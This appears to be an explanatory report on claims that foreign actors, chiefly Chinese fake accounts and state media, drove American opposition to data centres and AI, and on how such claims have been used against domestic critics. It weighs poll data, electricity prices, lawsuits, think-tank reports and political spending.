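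Alethea also includes Facebook groups run by people in Bangladesh, such as "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana". 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti Data Center Slop With AI* counts hundreds of similar pages. A common image shows farmland with a message mown into it, saying that the land is not worth giving up for a data centre. The pages adapt the image to each state, so the Michigan version has a large lake.

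There is no public evidence that a government runs these pages. In *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, a June 2026 article, Graphika's Dina Sadek says they may exist only to make money. That seems likely, because owners who earn money from attention would post about whatever Americans are angry about. They would also have a reason to seek large audiences, so the pages could reach far more people than the Chinese accounts did.

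Graphika had by then tracked opposition to data centres for a year on platforms including Facebook, Bluesky and TikTok. Sadek said Graphika had not yet seen an organised or large-scale campaign that it could trace to a foreign actor. She named two exceptions, the Bangladeshi pages and a network that used AI-generated avatars on several platforms. The network commented on many social issues and mentioned American technology companies only sporadically. Graphika sells its research to companies that worry about online campaigns, so it had little commercial reason to play down a threat.

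### Earlier campaigns against strategic industries

OpenAI compares the attack on its reputation with a 2022 campaign in which the Chinese network Spamouflage attacked Lynas, an Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas. China dominates the production of these metals, which are essential for strong magnets, among other things. Fake accounts posed as Texans worried about pollution and health, and posted in a Facebook group whose members were likely to agree. The network then attacked Appia, a Canadian company, and USA Rare Earth after announcements about new North American production. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) and the security company Mandiant both concluded that the network wanted to damage China's competitors.

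In both the rare-earth campaign and the 2026 campaign, the operators pretended to be locals and used a real environmental or economic worry against an industry that China cares about. The motive is clearer in the rare-earth campaign, because the network targeted three companies that had little in common except that they might weaken China's hold on the market.

OpenAI also points out that the campaign against it followed a Communist Party meeting in October 2025 that made AI a priority for China's next five-year plan. The previous plan had named rare-earth materials as a priority before the 2022 attacks. This is weak evidence, since five-year plans list so many priorities that almost any attack on a foreign technology company would match one.

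Shadow Play, the YouTube network with 120 million views, praised Chinese technology instead. Its channels had published more than 4,500 videos, many with AI-generated voices, when ASPI exposed it in December 2023. The videos claimed that China was winning the contest over chips and rare earths and that the United States was in decline. ASPI thought the operator spoke Mandarin and might be a company with some state funding or encouragement, but could not identify it.

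Linvill told Michigan Public in June that Chinese bots weren't posting much about American data centres (*The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026). He said state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centres, because China generally cares most about what foreigners think of it.

### Polls and electricity bills

Opposition to local data centres was already widespread when OpenAI and X published their findings.

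| Poll | Date | Opposed to a data centre nearby | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | Evenly split | Evenly split |
| University of Pennsylvania | February and March 2026 | 49 percent | Not reported |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71 percent | Not reported |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | 71 percent | 21 percent |
| Harvard and MIT | Reported in June 2026 | 32 percent | 40 percent |
| University of Pennsylvania | August 2026 | 61 percent | Not reported |

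Gallup and the University of Pennsylvania polled at about the same time and got results 22 points apart, probably because of the wording of the questions or the answers on offer. Changes within one series are therefore more informative than differences between pollsters, and both repeated polls show a large rise in opposition. Gallup also found that 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans were opposed, according to Roth (2026), in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*. Only 53 percent of those surveyed opposed a nuclear power station near them.

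The 12-point rise that the University of Pennsylvania measured is hard to attribute to the fake accounts. Every post that Linvill found dates from January 2026, and the university's first survey took place in February and March, so the rise came after those posts had stopped.

An even bigger problem is that the known accounts reached too few people to explain more than a small fraction of the change. Suppose that each of X's 200 accounts posted three times, that each post reached 1,000 American adults whom no other post reached, and that all of them switched from supporting data centres to opposing them. Even with these assumptions, which are very generous for accounts with almost no followers, only 600,000 people would have changed their minds. That is about 0.2 percent of 270 million adults, whereas a 12-point rise represents about 32 million. An undiscovered campaign could have been much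 larger.

Rising electricity bills provide a simpler explanation. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* cites a Goldman Sachs finding that electricity prices rose 6.9 percent in the year to February 2026. In the PJM auction that the fake accounts complained about, the price reached its cap of $333.44 per megawatt per day, and PJM still secured less capacity than it wanted. At that price, the share for a household using 2 kilowatts at peak demand is 0.002 × 333.44 × 365, or about $243 a year, compared with about $21 at the 2024–25 price of $28.92. Actual bills depend on the state and the supplier, but the increase is large enough for people to notice.

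Data centres caused part of this increase. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of the 2025–26 auction to their existing and expected demand. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. The fake accounts' argument was therefore reasonable for Maryland, but would have been weaker in some other states.

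Politicians also say they were responding to their constituents. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, froze data-centre construction in August 2026. He said that China was trying to influence the debate but had nothing to do with his decision. No governor would admit to following Chinese propaganda, so his denial is weak evidence by itself. But he also gave the reason that demand for power was five times what Texas could supply, which others can check.

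### How to isolate a foreign contribution

All this makes a large foreign effect unlikely but doesn't measure a small one. The obvious way to measure one would be to compare people who saw the posts with people who didn't, as Eady and colleagues did for Russia's 2016 campaign. If 5,000 people saw the posts, a national survey of 1,500 would most likely include none of them, so researchers would have to recruit known viewers, whom only X could identify.

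To measure how persuasive the material is, researchers could randomly divide people into three groups and show one group nothing, another a genuine article about the PJM auction, and the third the same article with the ChatGPT comic beside it. Suppose that opposition was 61 percent in the first group, 65 percent in the second and 66 percent in the third. The article would then have raised opposition by four points and the comic by one more. By the usual statistical standards, the researchers would need about 35,000 people in each of the last two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one-point difference. To estimate how many people the comics persuaded outside the experiment, they would then have to multiply that effect by the number who saw them, which seems to be close to zero.

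The Bangladeshi pages would be a better subject because they may have a real audience. Researchers might compare American states where the pages appeared early with those where they appeared late. But people who want clicks probably choose states where residents are already angry, so opposition could be rising faster there anyway. Meta could avoid this problem by hiding the pages from a random sample of users for some months, then surveying them and other users. This would still measure the effect of foreign businesses, not foreign governments, unless somebody showed that a government was paying them.

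None of these methods would catch an operation that influenced a few important people. A county council may have only five or seven members, and one persuasive message to the right member could matter more than a million views. To find such an operation, investigators would have to trace a phrase, picture or false claim from a fake account to a public hearing or local newspaper. The genuine news stories would be almost useless as evidence, because residents could have read them anywhere. OpenAI looked for signs that either operation had spread beyond its own accounts and found no meaningful ones.

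### Findings since September 2026

The clearest new evidence of Chinese activity concerns the midterm elections. The key findings of Graphika's October report on Spamouflage list attacks on the integrity of elections and on American democracy, but don't mention data centres. Graphika found that most engagement came from inside the network, but one account, SpeedySMM, regularly got reactions from real users as well as fake ones.

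*Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) quotes Linvill, who sees "no chance" that Spamouflage would change the outcome of a real political debate. He thinks it is better at silencing critics of China abroad, whom it frequently harasses.

The Chinese embassy's spokesperson, Liu Chang, told Tang that China "has never and will never interfere" in American elections. The statement does not answer the accusations about data centres, and China's government does not seem to have addressed them in any detail. The government could deny ordering the posts without denying that a Chinese company wrote them.

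### Campaigns against other countries' AI

The closest foreign parallel is Russia's disinformation campaign against the Firebird data centre in Armenia, which was more dishonest than anything the Chinese operators are known to have posted about American data centres. According to Alethea, a page imitating the technology site TechCrunch carried an invented warning of a magnitude 7.4 earthquake within 35 days. Another story, published on a fake Gizmodo page under a real journalist's name, said the local power supply couldn't support the centre. The Russian operators made up specific facts that a resident or an investor could check, so the stories were alarming but fairly easy to disprove, whereas fact-checkers have nothing to correct when operators share news articles about real electricity prices.

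No comparable covert campaign against China's AI programme has become public. Such a campaign would be harder to carry out, since Chinese censors can delete posts and residents have less power to block construction.

In the closest known American case, the US military used fake accounts during the pandemic to make Filipinos distrust China's Sinovac vaccine, Reuters reported in June 2024. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that posed mostly as Filipinos. The campaign ran from 2020 to mid-2021, and the public learned of it about three years after it ended. A similar operation against Chinese AI models in other countries could stay hidden for just as long.

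## Domestic campaigns about AI and the charge of foreign influence

The fake accounts that criticised American data centres reached almost nobody, but supporters of the data centres soon used them to accuse domestic opponents of working for China. Companies and investors on several sides of the AI debate were also paying for political advertising, some of it about the Chinese threat. China's government used American hostility to promote its own AI programme at home.

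### Kevin O'Leary and the Utah data centre

In April 2026 the Canadian investor Kevin O'Leary, known from the television show *Shark Tank*, announced a 40,000-acre data-centre campus called Stratos in Box Elder County, Utah. He said on Fox that America needed such projects to keep up with China. He also said most people disliked data centres "for good reason", because they could raise electricity bills, and promised his would generate its own power. The county received nearly 4,000 public comments before it approved the project on 4 May.

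A week later O'Leary told Fox Business that his data scientists had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. He named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies, along with several people connected to them. The complaint in the defamation suit that followed (Alliance for a Better Utah, 2026) lists at least ten media appearances in which he made such claims. It is one side's account, but it quotes broadcasts that anyone can check.

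As evidence, O'Leary cited 90 pages of internet addresses behind hostile activity on his social media accounts, which he said he had given to the government. The addresses couldn't show who funded the Alliance, a nonprofit in Salt Lake City. He also said tax filings proved that the Alliance got money from Arabella, which he called a Chinese organisation. Arabella Advisors was an American consultancy. Its critics complain about foreign money in the network of funds it managed, but they usually name a Swiss donor.

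According to the complaint, neither the chart O'Leary held up on air nor the web page it came from mentioned China. O'Leary spoke of millions of dollars, but an NPR report carried by Michigan Public found that the Alliance's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, similar to earlier years.

On 21 May the head of O'Leary's data-centre company said it was not accusing any local organiser of acting for a foreign government. Three days later O'Leary returned to Fox and talked about "foreign dark money". On 25 June, after the groups' lawyers had demanded a retraction, he posted on Instagram that he had "no evidence" that China or its Communist Party funded them, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Fox host who had first interviewed him apologised the next day.

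The Alliance, Elevate and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox on 15 July. KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims* describes a second suit, filed in October by Taylor Knuth, who had left the Alliance more than a month before O'Leary named him on television. Knuth says his job leads dried up afterwards. According to KSL, O'Leary has asked the court to dismiss the first case, arguing that his remarks were "argument and rhetorical hyperbole", and Fox calls them opinion. Those descriptions fit poorly with O'Leary's earlier statements that the claims were "irrefutable" and that he had proved them from tax records. No ruling on the merits was publicly known by early December 2026.

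The accusation spread much further than the Chinese posts about data centres had. According to the complaint, O'Leary's posts of the first interview drew over 650,000 views, clips of a later one drew 1.9 million, and his appearance on Tucker Carlson's YouTube channel drew more than a million. Even so, Utah's Republican Senate president demanded a 75 percent cut in the project's size, O'Leary agreed, and by September the plan seemed to be on hold because of another lawsuit.

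### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

O'Leary's claims were unusually crude. The most influential version of the argument came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin and American computing infrastructure. Its paper *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) describes three supposed routes of foreign influence on the debate: state media, a network of left-wing groups and the charitable foundations of foreign billionaires. The paper's author, Sam Lyman, worked for a company that builds AI infrastructure and then wrote speeches for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

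The state-media part of the charge is well documented, because the Chinese and Russian outlets published under their own names. Lyman cites China Daily and CGTN stories about rising American electricity bills, and points out that China halves the energy bills of some of its own data centres. The contrast is fair, but it shows that Beijing wants Chinese AI to succeed and does little to explain why people in Utah object to a data centre.

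The second part concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai who sold his company and gave much of the money to left-wing groups. A Fox News review that Lyman cites put his gifts to six American nonprofits at about $278 million between 2017 and 2023. The New York Times found in 2023 that Singham worked closely with China's state media. According to The Washington Times (2026), he says he does not work at the direction of the Chinese Communist Party.

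Those findings are serious, but most aren't about data centres. Lyman's examples from Tricontinental, Singham's think tank, are mainly criticisms of American controls on chip exports. His clearest example about data centres is a January 2026 article by CodePink, an anti-war group that, according to the Times, got about a quarter of its budget from Singham's network. Lyman also finds it suspicious that two of the network's outlets published articles on the same day. One article was about Chinese technology and the other was about AI in the war with Iran, so the timing is very weak evidence of a coordinated campaign against data centres.

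The third part covers money from European donors. Lyman reports that six foreign-linked charities gave more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, and that a "significant portion" now reaches organisations opposed to data centres. The only total he gives for such organisations is $39 million, received by 12 groups from mostly Swiss, British and Danish donors. That would be roughly 2 percent of the $2 billion, but the two figures come from different reports and may not cover the same donors. The 12 groups also work on many other issues, so the $39 million doesn't measure spending on data centres.

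Lyman's inferences from timing are weaker still. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national freeze on new data centres 107 days after more than 230 organisations signed a letter asking for one. Lyman takes this speed as a sign of coordination. The organisations did coordinate, since they signed the same public letter, but the timing is not evidence that the Chinese government was involved. Lyman also objects that Sanders invited two Chinese experts with government posts to a panel on AI risk, where one called for cooperation on safety, but five months later Donald Trump's government agreed to a regular dialogue with China on AI.

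Lyman leaves it to the authorities to establish whether his three routes are formally coordinated. Several of the groups he accuses told the Washington Post that they had no Chinese funding or involvement. Domino Theory, a news site, criticised the report for lacking rigorous independent investigation. Roth quotes Lyman telling the New York Times that some of the opposition was "organic".

### The letters from Congress

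On 4 June three Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by its chairman, Brett Guthrie, wrote to the FBI and the president's science advisers and asked for a briefing by 18 June. According to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026), the letter cited evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign campaigns against American AI. The Republicans relied on Lyman's report and one by Power The Future, a right-leaning group. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) notes that neither report establishes direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign.

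Food & Water Watch, which had organised much of the push for a freeze, called the accusations "disingenuous attacks" and attributed opposition to energy bills, water use and pollution. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, said there was "compelling evidence" of foreign involvement. When reporters asked Trump about it, he said he wasn't worried.

On 10 June, Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation. His letter cites only two sources, Lyman's report and the 2023 New York Times investigation (Cotton, 2026). OpenAI published its evidence of Chinese posts about data centres the same day, so the letter did not draw on the best evidence of actual Chinese activity.

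Cotton also made a claim stronger than its source. Lyman had reported an accusation by Delhi police, who called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network in a charge sheet against an Indian news outlet. Later in his report, Lyman wrote that the payments had been "judicially identified" as Chinese, which suggests a court finding. Cotton's letter stated that "various investigations" had found China to be the paymaster.

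Representative Lance Gooden of Texas made a third request on 21 July. Gooden (2026) cites OpenAI as well as Lyman. All three letters drew on the same think-tank report, so they are not three separate reasons for concern.

None of the requests had led to a publicly known charge or finding by early December 2026. When Lyman's report came out in May, nobody in Singham's network had faced charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign principal to register. The FBI may have been investigating in secret. Lyman overstated the case in claiming that the public evidence already met the legal threshold and that the government was choosing not to act.

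### Money, amplification and direction

Much of the confusion comes from treating foreign funding, amplification and direction as the same thing. Only direction makes a group a proxy. A group can take a foreign donation and spend it exactly as it had planned, and foreign accounts can repeat its posts without its knowledge.

| Charge | What would prove it | What is public about data centres |
|---|---|---|
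| Foreign money | Bank records, grant lists or tax filings that follow a payment from the donor to the group | European foundations funded some opponents, mostly for general work; Singham, an American, funded others |
| Foreign amplification | Platform records that tie the accounts to each other and to an operator abroad | Chinese fake accounts and foreign state media repeated the complaints |
| Foreign direction | Instructions, contracts, drafts sent for approval, or testimony from someone involved | Nothing that shows a foreign government directing an American group |

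The Tenet Media case shows what evidence of foreign direction can look like. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by well-known conservative commentators. The indictment quoted messages in which the Russians discussed what the company should post, and alleged that they had invented a wealthy European backer to hide the source of the money. These accusations were unproven but specific enough to test in court. The commentators said they had been deceived.

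The case is also a reason not to dismiss the charge of foreign influence entirely. Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who looked for the fake accounts on X, told NPR that he couldn't rule out secret Chinese payments to influencers. But he thought China had no need to make them, because plenty of Americans already opposed data centres.

### American money in the AI debate

American companies also invoke China when they lobby under their own names. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones lost the right to use copyrighted works. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the lobbying wasn't covert, since the company published the document and readers knew whose argument it was.

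Election spending is usually less transparent. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, but it must report its donors. The largest one devoted to AI, Leading the Future, opposes what it considers excessive state regulation. It said it raised $125 million in 2025, but its federal filings for that year showed about $50 million, nearly all from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The larger figure presumably included pledges.

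Meta put $20 million into a separate committee for state elections in California. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors. Its allied super PACs must report what they receive from it, but those reports don't show where it got the money. Anthropic's gift is known because the company announced it. All these sums predate the main part of the 2026 campaign, so the final totals will be higher.

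An advertisement may not reveal what its donors want, even when their names are public. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Its allies ran advertisements attacking him over his past work for the data company Palantir and over that company's contracts with immigration authorities. A voter who saw them was unlikely to guess that the sponsors' main concern was AI regulation.

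Influencers can hide the sponsor altogether. Wired reported in 2026 that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, was paying for social media posts that praised American AI and presented Chinese AI as a threat. Viewers who see a label such as "ad" know that somebody paid for the post, but not that the money came from a group linked to AI investors. Build American AI can also keep its donors private. If neither the influencer nor the nonprofit says who is paying, the campaign is covert in the sense used here, even though everyone involved is American.

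Both sides have used the technique. According to Lyman's report, a House committee is investigating the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large left-wing donor, over a secret programme to pay influencers. The campaign Wired described also used real people rather than AI-generated personas, which makes sense because the sponsor was paying for an audience that already trusted the speaker.

### What China tells its own public

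China's leaders point to American hostility to win support for their AI policies, much as American companies do with China's ambition. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to become self-reliant in AI, and state media often cite American chip controls as the reason. The success of DeepSeek's R1 that January fitted this message because a Chinese company seemed to have overcome the restrictions. A few days later, humanoid robots danced in the state broadcaster's New Year gala, one of the most watched programmes in the world.

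Propaganda on China's state broadcaster is open, because Chinese viewers know who runs it. State media can also be open about using AI. The state news agency Xinhua introduced AI-generated presenters in 2018 and advertised them as an achievement.

Censorship is harder to see, because readers don't know what is missing. In September 2025 China's internet regulator began a two-month campaign against posts that stirred up "negative emotions", including claims that hard work is useless. A graduate who wrote that chatbots had made her degree worthless could easily have wondered whether her post was allowed, even though the campaign wasn't aimed at critics of AI.

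Some criticism of AI does reach the public in China. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan complained that Baidu's driverless cars were taking their customers, and Chinese social media users discussed the dispute widely. In December 2025 the labour authorities in Beijing publicised a case in which a company had unlawfully dismissed a man after AI took over his work. The government seems willing to admit that AI can put people out of work, especially when officials can present themselves as protecting workers. An organised campaign to stop a data centre would be a much bigger challenge to the government.

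All this makes it hard to interpret the survey in which 84 percent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI. Many probably are optimistic, after decades in which new technology came with rising incomes. Others may have heard little criticism, or may give the answer that seems safe. Researchers could check with a list experiment. They show one group several harmless statements and ask each person only how many they agree with. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing any individual's view.

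Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method to measure support for the Communist Party in a 2024 paper in *The China Quarterly*. About 90 percent of people expressed support when asked directly, compared with between 50 and 70 percent in the list experiments. The gap would probably be smaller for AI, which is a less dangerous subject than the party, but 84 percent may still be too high.

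### Ignoring interference or dismissing dissent

Governments can mistakenly ignore a real foreign operation because its content sounds like ordinary complaint, or treat ordinary complaint as a foreign operation. Richards points out that the second mistake is tempting because dissent becomes easier to dismiss once people associate it with a foreign power. Roth fears that critics of AI will start to censor themselves to avoid the accusation.

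The kind of evidence in Lyman's report makes the second mistake likely. Suppose that a foreign government secretly directs two of the 230 organisations that signed the letter about data centres. An investigator flags every group that has taken foreign money or repeated an argument found in Chinese state media, which catches both proxies and a fifth of the other 228 groups, or about 46. Only two of the 48 flagged groups, about 4 percent, are proxies. The number of proxies and the share of other groups flagged are hypothetical, and the real number of proxies may well be zero. Such a test could still help investigators decide where to look, but it would be a very poor basis for naming people on television.

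False accusations also make real operations harder to expose. People who saw O'Leary withdraw his claims have reason to doubt the next warning about China, even one backed by login records and payment slips. Investigators who publish their evidence, and say plainly when they find no link to local groups, give people more reason to believe them. OpenAI came close to this standard in June, when Ben Nimmo told reporters that the Chinese operation had not created the debate.

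Lyman proposes that Congress require advocacy groups to disclose foreign funding. This is sensible and would answer some of his questions, but the American donors behind Build American AI and Public First Action could still remain anonymous. A rule that covered every large donor would be fairer and would make it easier to spot foreign money routed through an American intermediary. But it would also expose more people to the treatment that the Utah plaintiffs describe, including threats to their safety after O'Leary named them.
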